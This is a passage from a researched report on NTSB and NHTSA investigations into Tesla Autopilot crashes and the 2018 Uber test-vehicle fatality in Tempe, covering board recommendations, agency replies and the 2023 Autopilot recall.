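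The NTSB asked Tesla for any studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on. Tesla's counsel replied, "we don't have any data analysis on user habits", and said the company relied on engineering experience, customer complaints, social media and reviews of incidents.

### Delray Beach

The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one at Williston. A 50-year-old man was driving his Model 3 to work before dawn on US Highway 441, at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. A truck came out of a farm's private driveway, slowed at the stop sign without stopping, and began to cross the highway. The car hit the side of the trailer and went underneath, tearing off the car's roof. It then coasted 1,680 feet. The Tesla driver died. The truck driver felt a push, got out, found scuff marks but no car, and phoned his company to report a hit-and-run.

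Highway 441 has a median there, but 34 side roads and driveways join it within the surrounding five miles. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the driver switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before it. The car detected no torque on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At 69 mph, the software would have shown its first reminder to hold the wheel after about 25 seconds, or nearly half a mile, so Autopilot had not been on long enough to show one. The collision warning and emergency braking did not operate. Tesla told the board that it had not designed them for crossing traffic.

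The board attributed the driver's inattention to "overreliance on automation", but the evidence for this is weaker than it was in the Williston crash. Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds, too short a time for him to become complacent on that trip, so any overreliance must have been a habit from earlier drives. That is possible, since he had owned the car for about three months and drove the route every day, but his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car. The car may also fail to detect a light touch on the wheel.

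He had less time to react than the Williston driver, too. Security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck started to cross only after that. At 69 mph, a car travels about 400 feet in four seconds. The board concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action. That seems right, since even late braking would count as evasive action, and he took none.

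The board's probable cause followed its Williston wording, listing the truck driver's failure to yield first and the car driver's inattention second. The board went further in the contributing factors, naming Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking such limits. A year before the crash, NHTSA had declined to develop one.

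| Crash | Hands on the wheel with Autopilot on | Road | Where Autopilot's design appears in the NTSB's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes | Divided highway with cross traffic | Contributing factor |
| Culver City, 2018 | Detected for 78 seconds in 29 minutes | Freeway | Probable cause |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Not detected for about a third of the time, including the last 6 seconds | Freeway with worn lane markings | Probable cause (steering) and contributing factor (driver monitoring) |
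| Delray Beach, 2019 | Not detected for the last 7.7 of 9.9 seconds | Divided highway with cross traffic | Contributing factor |

Most of the board's 2020 findings about Autopilot repeat those of 2017. Both times, it found that steering torque was a poor measure of attention, that drivers could use the system on unsuitable roads, that emergency braking missed objects it was not designed to recognise, and that ordinary crash recorders did not show whether automation was on.

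The two main recommendations to Tesla would have helped in different crashes. If Tesla had followed H-17-41 and kept Autopilot off roads with cross traffic, the Delray Beach driver could not have switched it on. That limit would not have helped in Culver City, where the crash happened on a freeway, the kind of road Tesla meant the system for. At Mountain View it would have helped only if the software could also have recognised worn lane markings and refused to continue. H-17-42, on monitoring the driver, was more likely to have helped in those two crashes.

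The board also wrote that the Delray Beach crash might have been prevented if NHTSA had acted on H-17-38 and verified that makers enforced their limits. This is harder to accept, because NHTSA would have had to develop a method, test the cars and persuade or force Tesla to change them within 17 months, while Tesla could have changed its own software in that time.

### Tesla's argument that the limits do not apply

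During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla did tell the board why it would not restrict Autopilot to certain roads. It wrote that "operational design domain limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems", because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. The company added that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

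Tesla attributed the first part of this to the SAE standard that defines the levels of automation. The NTSB pointed out that the standard describes the domain of a Level 2 system as limited. Tesla had also set its own limits. Before drivers could enable Autosteer in a car like Huang's, they had to accept an on-screen message saying that Tesla had designed it for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. Highway 441 does not fit that description. Tesla had a stronger case if it meant only that nobody could make it enforce the limits in software, since only the NTSB had asked it to.

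A crash can almost never refute the second part of the claim, about the attentive driver, because if the driver was inattentive, the claim's condition was not met. The important question is how often drivers stay attentive over months of commuting in a car that usually steers itself well.

Manuals and warning screens can only tell a driver that the system might fail somewhere. Huang knew where it failed, had caught it there at least twice, and had complained about it to a friend that same week, yet he was not watching when it happened again. If someone with that much warning could not keep up his attention, it is hard to see how a design that depends on every driver's attention could be safe. Tesla took his inattention, despite this knowledge, as proof that he was responsible. The NTSB wrote that Tesla had "created a system designed to fail", because the misuse was foreseeable.

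Tesla could have made a better argument from crash rates. These four crashes cannot show that people crash more with Autopilot than without it. Drivers of ordinary cars use phones too. In a 2018 federal survey cited by the board, nearly 10% of American drivers were using one at a typical moment in daylight. An ordinary car will drift out of its lane if its driver plays a game for long enough, and Autopilot might well prevent some of the resulting crashes.

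But to make that argument, Tesla would have needed to know how people used the system, and its lawyers had said it had no analysis of that. It did have logs from a large number of cars, which it could have analyzed. Without that analysis, Tesla had little basis for assuming that its customers met the condition its safety claim depended on.

### The 2020 recommendations

The board adopted the Mountain View report on 25 February 2020, with nine new recommendations, none of them addressed to Tesla. It repeated its earlier recommendations H-17-41 and H-17-42, marked Tesla's response to both as unacceptable, and turned to NHTSA, which had the power to make Tesla act.

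In recommendation H-20-2, the board asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, the foreseeability of misuse and drivers' ability to use it outside its intended domain posed an unreasonable risk to safety. It also asked NHTSA to use its enforcement authority to make Tesla correct any defect it found. Recall law uses "unreasonable risk" as its test for a defect, so the board was asking NHTSA to consider a recall.

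Another three recommendations concerned driver monitoring across the industry. The board asked NHTSA (H-20-3) and SAE International (H-20-7) to work together on performance standards for Level 2 cars. The standards should minimise driver disengagement, prevent complacency and account for foreseeable misuse. In H-20-4, the board asked NHTSA to require every new Level 2 passenger car to meet them. As in H-17-42, the board did not specify a test that a system must pass, but this time it asked NHTSA and SAE to write one.

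After Huang's crash, the board sought design changes to phones as well as cars. In H-20-8, it asked nine phone makers, including Apple, Google and Samsung, to lock distracting functions automatically when a vehicle is moving, and to make this the default on new and existing phones. Apple already offered an optional setting that silenced calls and messages, but a survey had found that only about one in five iPhone owners had set it to come on automatically. In 2014, Apple had also patented a way to lock a driver's phone. In H-20-9, the board asked Apple, which had no policy on phone use at the wheel, to ban its employees from using phones while driving except in emergencies. It asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, to press employers to adopt such policies (H-20-5) and to penalise those that ignored the danger (H-20-6).

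At the public meeting, board members and staff were frustrated with both Tesla and NHTSA. KQED reported that Robert Molloy, the NTSB's director of highway safety, said nothing was more disappointing than seeing the two ignore recommendations. Vice chairman Bruce Landsberg pointed to Tesla's description of Autopilot as a "beta", or trial version. He said that if a system has known bugs, it is "probably pretty foreseeable that somebody's going to have a problem with it". Jennifer Homendy, then an ordinary board member, wrote a separate statement that all four of her colleagues joined. It was almost entirely about NHTSA, which she accused of waiting for people to die before using its recall powers.

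### NHTSA's reply

NHTSA (2020) answered on 22 June and told the board what grade it wanted for each recommendation. It twice asked for "Closed, Reconsidered", which the board uses when a recipient persuades it to drop a recommendation.

| Recommendation | NHTSA's answer | Grade it requested |
|---|---|---|
| H-20-1: test crash-avoidance systems against crossing vehicles, roadside barriers and other common obstacles | Had published draft research tests, some with crossing traffic, and might add them to its new-car ratings later | Open, Acceptable Response |
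| H-20-2: evaluate Autopilot for unreasonable risk | Monitored all new technology and had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted | Closed, Reconsidered |
| H-20-3 and H-20-4: write and require driver-monitoring standards | Was doing research, had a liaison with the SAE committees, and would consider action afterwards | Open, Acceptable Response |
| H-15-4 (from 2015): test crash avoidance at high speeds | Was exploring similar tests and expected to finish the research in 2020 | Open, Acceptable Response |
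| H-17-38: verify that makers confine Level 2 systems to suitable conditions | Complex, costly, potentially impractical and unlikely to change the technology | Closed, Reconsidered |
| H-17-37, H-17-39 and H-17-40: define, record and report automation data | Was working with standards bodies and starting research | Open, Acceptable Response |

NHTSA gave its fullest reasons on recommendation H-17-38. It wrote that a domain has many dimensions, including speed, weather, light, traffic and type of road, that systems differ widely between makers, and that a software update can change them overnight. By law, a federal standard must be objective and practicable, and NHTSA doubted that one standard could cover all of this. It also noted that testers cannot switch on a system at a closed track to check its other safeguards if the system works only on mapped public roads.

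These are good objections to a single test for everything, but weaker ones to a test of road type alone, the limit that mattered in both Florida crashes. The board had asked for a verification method, and NHTSA largely answered as if it had asked for a binding standard.

In recommendation H-20-2, the board had asked NHTSA to evaluate three things about Autopilot. The agency discussed none of them in detail. It wrote that Level 2 technology requires a driver who is "actively engaged in the driving task at all times", which was essentially Tesla's position. Level 2 is defined by what drivers are supposed to do, but the crashes had raised the question of whether they do it.

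In most of its remaining answers, NHTSA promised research, after which it might consider taking action. Its answer on the data recommendations contained an unfinished edit. NHTSA wrote that it was "evaluating" better data logging, followed by the words "or researching" in capitals and brackets. The recommendations for driver-monitoring standards stayed open until 2026.

In August 2021, 14 months after the letter, NHTSA changed its mind and opened a defect investigation into Autopilot, covering 765,000 Teslas. Krisher reported that the agency cited 12 crashes in which Teslas had hit parked police and fire vehicles, injuring at least 17 people and killing one. The NTSB had described a crash of this type at Culver City. Since NHTSA cited the crashes, the NTSB's recommendation H-20-2 may have had little influence on the decision, though it had asked for something very similar. The investigation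 later led to a recall of Autopilot.

### The 2021 letter and changes without a reply

Homendy, by then chair of the NTSB, wrote to Musk on 25 October 2021, when Tesla was letting more owners try a trial version of "Full Self-Driving", software that extended Autopilot's functions to city streets. According to a Reuters account in Insurance Journal, she objected that Tesla was releasing the software without first fixing "the very design shortcomings" behind the fatal crashes in Florida and California. She wrote that if Musk was "serious about putting safety front and center", Tesla should complete the recommendations the board had made four years earlier. The letter contained no new evidence or requests, but it put pressure on Tesla through publicity. Tesla had by then disbanded its media relations department.

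Tesla never replied, possibly because it feared lawsuits, but this is a guess. California's transport department told the NTSB that it would respond to a 2017 recommendation about crash cushions only when litigation over an earlier crash allowed. A carmaker might similarly worry that a letter promising better safeguards would help a plaintiff argue that the old ones were inadequate. The five companies that did answer had less to fear, since the board had not investigated fatal crashes of their automated cars.

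Yet Tesla kept changing Autopilot. An update in June 2018 tied the reminders to speed, with the first coming after 60 seconds without hands at 25 mph and after 10 seconds at 90 mph. The car would also immediately alert a driver whose hands were off the wheel if it detected unusual lane lines or had neither a valid lane nor a vehicle to follow. The same update added a warning and hard braking for some unidentified objects in the car's path. Tesla later began to monitor drivers with a camera in the cabin, much closer to what the NTSB had asked for in H-17-42.

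The board's influence on these changes is difficult to judge. Tesla told investigators that the new alert timings were meant to improve driver engagement, the subject of H-17-42. But the update came three months after Huang's death, amid heavy press coverage, and Tesla might have made it without any influence from the NTSB. General Motors was already selling a car with a camera that monitored the driver, so competition is another possible reason for the changes.

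In March 2018, nine days before the Mountain View crash, Tesla released a software update that improved the detection of faded lane markings, although the NTSB lists it among the changes made after the crash. Tesla tried 13 times to send the update to Huang's car, but each attempt failed because of a poor connection. The board could not say whether the new software would have saved him.

The June 2018 changes were an improvement on waiting two or three minutes, but they did not help the driver in Delray Beach, who crashed under the new schedule. European rules were stricter, setting a limit of 15 seconds when an American Tesla at 69 mph waited about 25. Even 15 seconds would have been too long to help the Delray Beach driver. But the European limit was law, and Tesla told the NTSB that it designed its European cars to meet it.

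## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, five days before Walter Huang's crash in Mountain View, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Tesla lost its party status in the Mountain View investigation that spring, but Uber remained a party to the Tempe investigation and had rebuilt much of its test programme before the NTSB published its report.

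Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a developmental automated driving system, a prototype that did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped in advance. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber was aiming for Level 4, at which a car needs no human supervision within its operational design domain. The prototype still needed supervision, so Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

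A Level 4 prototype and a Level 2 car on sale to the public both depend on a person noticing when the automation fails. The NTSB (2023) made this comparison in comments on automated trucks, calling the human "a critical component of the system". Unlike Tesla's drivers, who were customers, Uber's operator was an employee with three weeks of training who had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. She could be fired for using a phone at the wheel, and a camera was pointed at her. Her supervision still failed, so better instructions for ordinary drivers are unlikely to be enough.

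### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact. Hard braking would have stopped it in 2.1 seconds, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
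| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The software used an object's type and earlier positions to predict where it would go. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The sensors tracked Herzberg all the way across the road, but the software repeatedly discarded the positions that showed she was crossing it.

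Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. The company did train its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

When the software finally predicted a collision, *action suppression* delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay for emergencies, defined as situations needing braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

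After the pause, the software braked to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, immediate braking would not have kept the car from hitting the pedestrian, though it might have reduced the impact speed. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted force. The software's best chance to avoid hitting her was in the 4.4 seconds before that point.

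The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Video shows that while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One of those looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier. She told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet to log events. The tablet recorded no such use, and streaming records show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip.

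The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. This seems right, but to avoid it she would have had little time to spare. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. In a test after the crash, a police officer saw a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for somebody.

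### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not rank conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The standard car's braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research also found, in a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

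Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two operators per car. Supervisors could have used Uber's cameras to see what a lone operator was doing, but they rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that, before the crash, anyone had checked the recordings of the operator involved.

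Uber had a reason for each of these decisions, but no one's main job was to consider their combined risk. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

No federal standard required emergency braking, so Uber broke no rule by switching it off. In 2017 guidance, NHTSA had listed 12 safety topics and encouraged developers to report how they dealt with each in a *safety self-assessment*. Developers could decline, and NHTSA did not evaluate the reports it received. Arizona had no application process for testing, and an executive order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it submitted nothing.

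The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

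*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they did not fully control. A probable cause that begins with the operator could encourage readers to assign blame this way, but the NTSB addressed none of its recommendations to operators.

### The recommendations and the answers

The board adopted six recommendations on 19 November 2019. The grades below for NHTSA and Arizona come from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026.

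| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB recommended | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing a prototype on public roads | Open, Unacceptable Response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports and decide whether the safeguards are adequate, including the monitoring of operators | Open, Unacceptable Response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open, Await Response |
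| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | Open, Await Response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures recommended to Arizona | Closed, Acceptable Action |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish building a safety management system | Closed, Exceeds Recommended Action |

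The administrators' association, which represents state officials, had the easiest task because it could satisfy the recommendation, H-19-51, by informing and encouraging its members, whatever they did afterwards. The NTSB closed the recommendation in December 2020.

Arizona had sent the NTSB no usable answer in more than six years, though it did legislate in that time. A presentation by the state's transport department (Arizona DOT, 2025) describes a 2021 law that codified the existing testing process, and separate authorisations for cars with and without a driver. Codifying existing practice would not by itself satisfy the NTSB, which wanted every developer to submit a risk plan and experts to review it.

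The NTSB's date of April 2024 for closing its recommendation to Uber is probably wrong. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving group, published an interview in which Robert Sumwalt, then NTSB chairman, discussed the grade as a recent decision and agreed that it was rare. Jennifer Homendy had replaced him by October 2021.

### What Uber changed before the report

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and commissioned an outside review alongside its own. By the time it resumed, on 20 December 2018, it had reversed most of the decisions that the NTSB would later criticise. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The software now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and allowed for people crossing anywhere. Uber also removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and quadrupled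 the rate at which braking could build up.

Uber put a second person back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department led by an experienced person from outside the company.

In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also reported that false alarms did not increase without action suppression. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this result does not show how the car would behave at the 45 mph it had reached in Tempe.

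H-19-52 asked Uber to finish building a *safety management system*, a company-wide arrangement for setting safety policy, assessing risks, checking that precautions work and training staff. Six months before the report, Uber had told investigators that it was already building one and expected to need four or five years. The NTSB's top grade is good evidence that Uber did the work, but weak evidence that the recommendation caused it.

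The investigation may have had more influence than the recommendation. The NTSB told Uber about safety problems as it found them, and its *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists Uber's head of system safety as a member of the group examining the company's operations. As a party to the investigation, Uber could therefore start fixing problems early. But Uber's two reviews also recommended changes in the same areas, so nobody can say how many changes the company would have made without the NTSB.

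### The dispute over safety self-assessments

At the meeting where the board adopted the report, Homendy mocked NHTSA's guidance for relying on voluntary action. The Nation Thailand quoted her as saying there was "a big difference" between "should", "encourage" and "shall". NHTSA responded publicly that all vehicles on the road required "a fully attentive operator at all times", a condition the Uber vehicle in Tempe had not met.

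NHTSA answered formally on 6 March 2020, within the 90-day deadline. NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to judge a prototype's safety from the information in such reports. It called voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider once there was more consensus. It asked the NTSB to grade both responses acceptable, but the NTSB graded them unacceptable.

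NHTSA had a point about the difficulty, since the NTSB itself acknowledged that a standard measure of how well a prototype perceives its surroundings would be hard to develop. Even without such a measure, though, a reviewer can ask whether anyone is checking that operators watch the road.

Pennsylvania was already asking such questions. After the Tempe crash, it began reviewing developers' plans for training operators and keeping them attentive. For tests above 25 mph, it wanted either a second person in the car or extra training for a lone operator. Six companies applied, and the state asked all of them for more information before granting a permit.

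Pennsylvania's scheme was also voluntary, which gives NHTSA's position some support. The state said every developer testing there had applied, because a permit signalled state approval. NHTSA offered no such approval, and by late 2019 only 16 developers had sent it a self-assessment, while 62 held testing permits in California. The NTSB (2021) later criticised a second voluntary NHTSA scheme, under which companies shared information about their tests, and described their reports as "generally devoid of technical and safety-relevant information".

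Making the reports compulsory would not have been enough. The NTSB described a minor crash in Las Vegas involving an automated shuttle. The operating company had told NHTSA that an attendant would always be positioned to take control, but the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. Uber could truthfully have reported in 2017 that it trained its operators, banned phones and had cameras in its cars. An evaluator would have had to ask how often anyone watched the recordings, so H-19-48 is the more important of the two recommendations.

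The consensus NHTSA was waiting for has been slow to form. In a report to Congress, NHTSA described its November 2025 workshop on automated driving and continuing research into ways to assess safety. Souweidane (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, listed changes to how NHTSA evaluates automated vehicles among the options for Congress, which could also make no changes.

### Why Uber cooperated

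Concern for its reputation partly explains Uber's choice. Its main business depended on people trusting it enough to get into a stranger's car, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public in May 2019. But the same concern can also lead a company to argue with investigators in public, as Tesla did.

The threat of prosecution is a weaker explanation for Uber's changes. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney announced that she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had made most of its changes by then, so the threat may have encouraged them, but Uber kept building its safety management system after it had passed. Prosecutors charged the vehicle's operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

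According to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*, Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash. It therefore also had less to fear from a civil suit, which removed one possible reason for saying little to investigators.

The loss of access to public roads probably mattered most. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. Uber needed to drive its prototype in traffic to develop it properly, and it obtained a Pennsylvania permit before it resumed testing. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced their requirements. Uber had to satisfy officials who could keep its cars off the road, while Tesla was already selling Autopilot and needed no testing permit to continue.

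## The Autopilot recall, a jury verdict and California's licensing case

Tesla needed no testing permit to sell Autopilot, but NHTSA could order a recall, a jury could award damages to people hurt in a crash, and California could suspend the licences that let Tesla build and sell cars there. All of them eventually used their powers or threatened to. The last column of the table below shows the time, in full years and months, since 28 September 2017, when the NTSB asked Tesla to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for (H-17-41) and to sense drivers' engagement more effectively (H-17-42).

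| Date | Event | Time since the 2017 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2021 | NHTSA orders makers to report crashes involving driving automation | 3 years 9 months |
| 13 August 2021 | NHTSA opens a defect investigation into Autopilot | 3 years 10 months |
| 8 June 2022 | NHTSA moves the investigation to its final stage | 4 years 8 months |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla files a recall of Autopilot | 6 years 2 months |
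| 25 April 2024 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked | 6 years 6 months |
| August 2025 | A federal jury in Miami finds Tesla partly at fault for a death | 7 years 10 months |
| December 2025 | California rules against Tesla over the names of its systems | 8 years 2 months |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA moves an investigation of Full Self-Driving to its final stage | 8 years 5 months |

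Some delay was reasonable, because in 2017 the NTSB was relying mainly on one fatal crash, and a defect case needs more evidence than that. But NHTSA eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part, all of them after Tesla had received the recommendations.

### From parked fire trucks to a defect

NHTSA began with 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes, including the Culver City crash the NTSB investigated. By the time it published *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA had removed one crash from the group and added six. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

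Detailed data were available for 11 of these 16 crashes. In all 11, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel before the crash, but the driver took no evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of the cars gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all during the final period of Autopilot use.

The NTSB had called steering torque a poor proxy for attention in 2017, largely on the evidence of one driver who repeatedly failed the test. NHTSA had now found drivers who passed the test and still crashed, which is better evidence for the same conclusion. The logs do not show where these drivers were looking. Some may have been watching the road and trusting the car to brake, but whether or not they were, having a hand on the wheel did not make them act.

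NHTSA also examined 191 crashes of other kinds and set aside 85 because something else had caused them or the data were inconclusive. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver had not responded adequately. In about a quarter, the main factor seemed to be the use of Autopilot in conditions where the owner's manual warned of its limits, such as on roads with cross traffic or in rain, snow or ice. The first group corresponds roughly to NTSB recommendation H-17-42 and the second to H-17-41.

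The agency had also shifted the emphasis of its legal reasoning. In June 2020 it told the NTSB that Level 2 systems require an engaged driver, and said little more on the matter. Two years later it wrote that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The counts below come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

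| What NHTSA concluded about the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver turned off Autosteer by moving the wheel, apparently without realising | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a trial version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
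| The data were insufficient | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or the crash was unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its case on the first three rows, which covered 467 crashes. For 109 of the frontal collisions, staff could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. That time was at least five seconds in 59 of the collisions and at least ten in 19. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

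One of NHTSA's examples closely resembles the Williston crash. In July 2023, nearly six years after the NTSB issued H-17-41, a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia. The car was travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

The investigation also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems, which the NTSB had never done in this depth. NHTSA sent information requests to Tesla and 12 other manufacturers, and its staff tested cars. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems they tested paused and resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak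 driver monitoring with a system that did so much and worked in so many places.

These figures do not show whether Autopilot makes Tesla's cars safer or more dangerous overall. NHTSA selected crashes in which the system was allegedly on, and it had no reliable figure for how often such crashes happen per mile. Tesla's cars mostly report a crash to the company when it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile connection can prevent even that report. NHTSA therefore relied on the circumstances of each crash, such as how long the hazard was visible. Such evidence is enough to show that a design leaves many drivers inattentive, which was the question in the defect case.

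### What Tesla recalled

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings between 16 October and 4 December 2023. Tesla decided on a recall on 5 December and filed the formal notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), a week later. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every car Tesla had sold in the United States with Autosteer.

In the notice, Tesla described the defect as controls whose "prominence and scope" might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer, but wrote that it was acting "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", in order to resolve the investigation. NHTSA wrote in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion". This overstates their agreement, because Tesla had agreed to call the problem a defect and accepted the duty to fix it, but had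 rejected the agency's reasoning.

During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla had told the NTSB that operational design domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems. In the recall notice, however, it told NHTSA that Autosteer "is designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", except when running with the feature for city streets. Tesla could have made the software enforce that limit.

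It chose extra warnings instead. The recall was a software update, sent over the air, with these main changes:

- more prominent visual alerts, and a simpler way of switching Autosteer on and off
- extra checks when a driver turned Autosteer on, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs
- eventual suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay responsible for the car

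The second item shows that drivers could still use Autosteer on roads it was not intended for, so the recall did not satisfy H-17-41. It came closer to satisfying H-17-42, since it added alerts and a penalty for ignoring them, but Tesla did not promise a better way to tell whether a driver was paying attention. The changes varied with a car's hardware.

Nearly 99% of the recalled cars (2,007,492) had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla had begun installing the new software on its production line within eight weeks of the first meeting about NHTSA's conclusions. The difficulty of changing the software was therefore probably not what kept Tesla from acting on the NTSB's recommendations for six years.

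### Whether the remedy worked

NHTSA closed the defect investigation and opened another into the repair on the same day. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars that fitted the earlier patterns. The agency also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

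The twenty crashes in a little over four months, among about two million cars, could have happened even if the repair had worked, because some drivers would still have been inattentive. NHTSA's own tests are stronger evidence that it failed. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency wrote to Tesla in May 2024 that, when the cabin camera was obscured, it could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

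The inquiry appears to be still open, and NHTSA could ask Tesla for a stronger remedy. So far, the practical result of the Autopilot investigation is the update that the agency itself doubted.

### The Standing General Order

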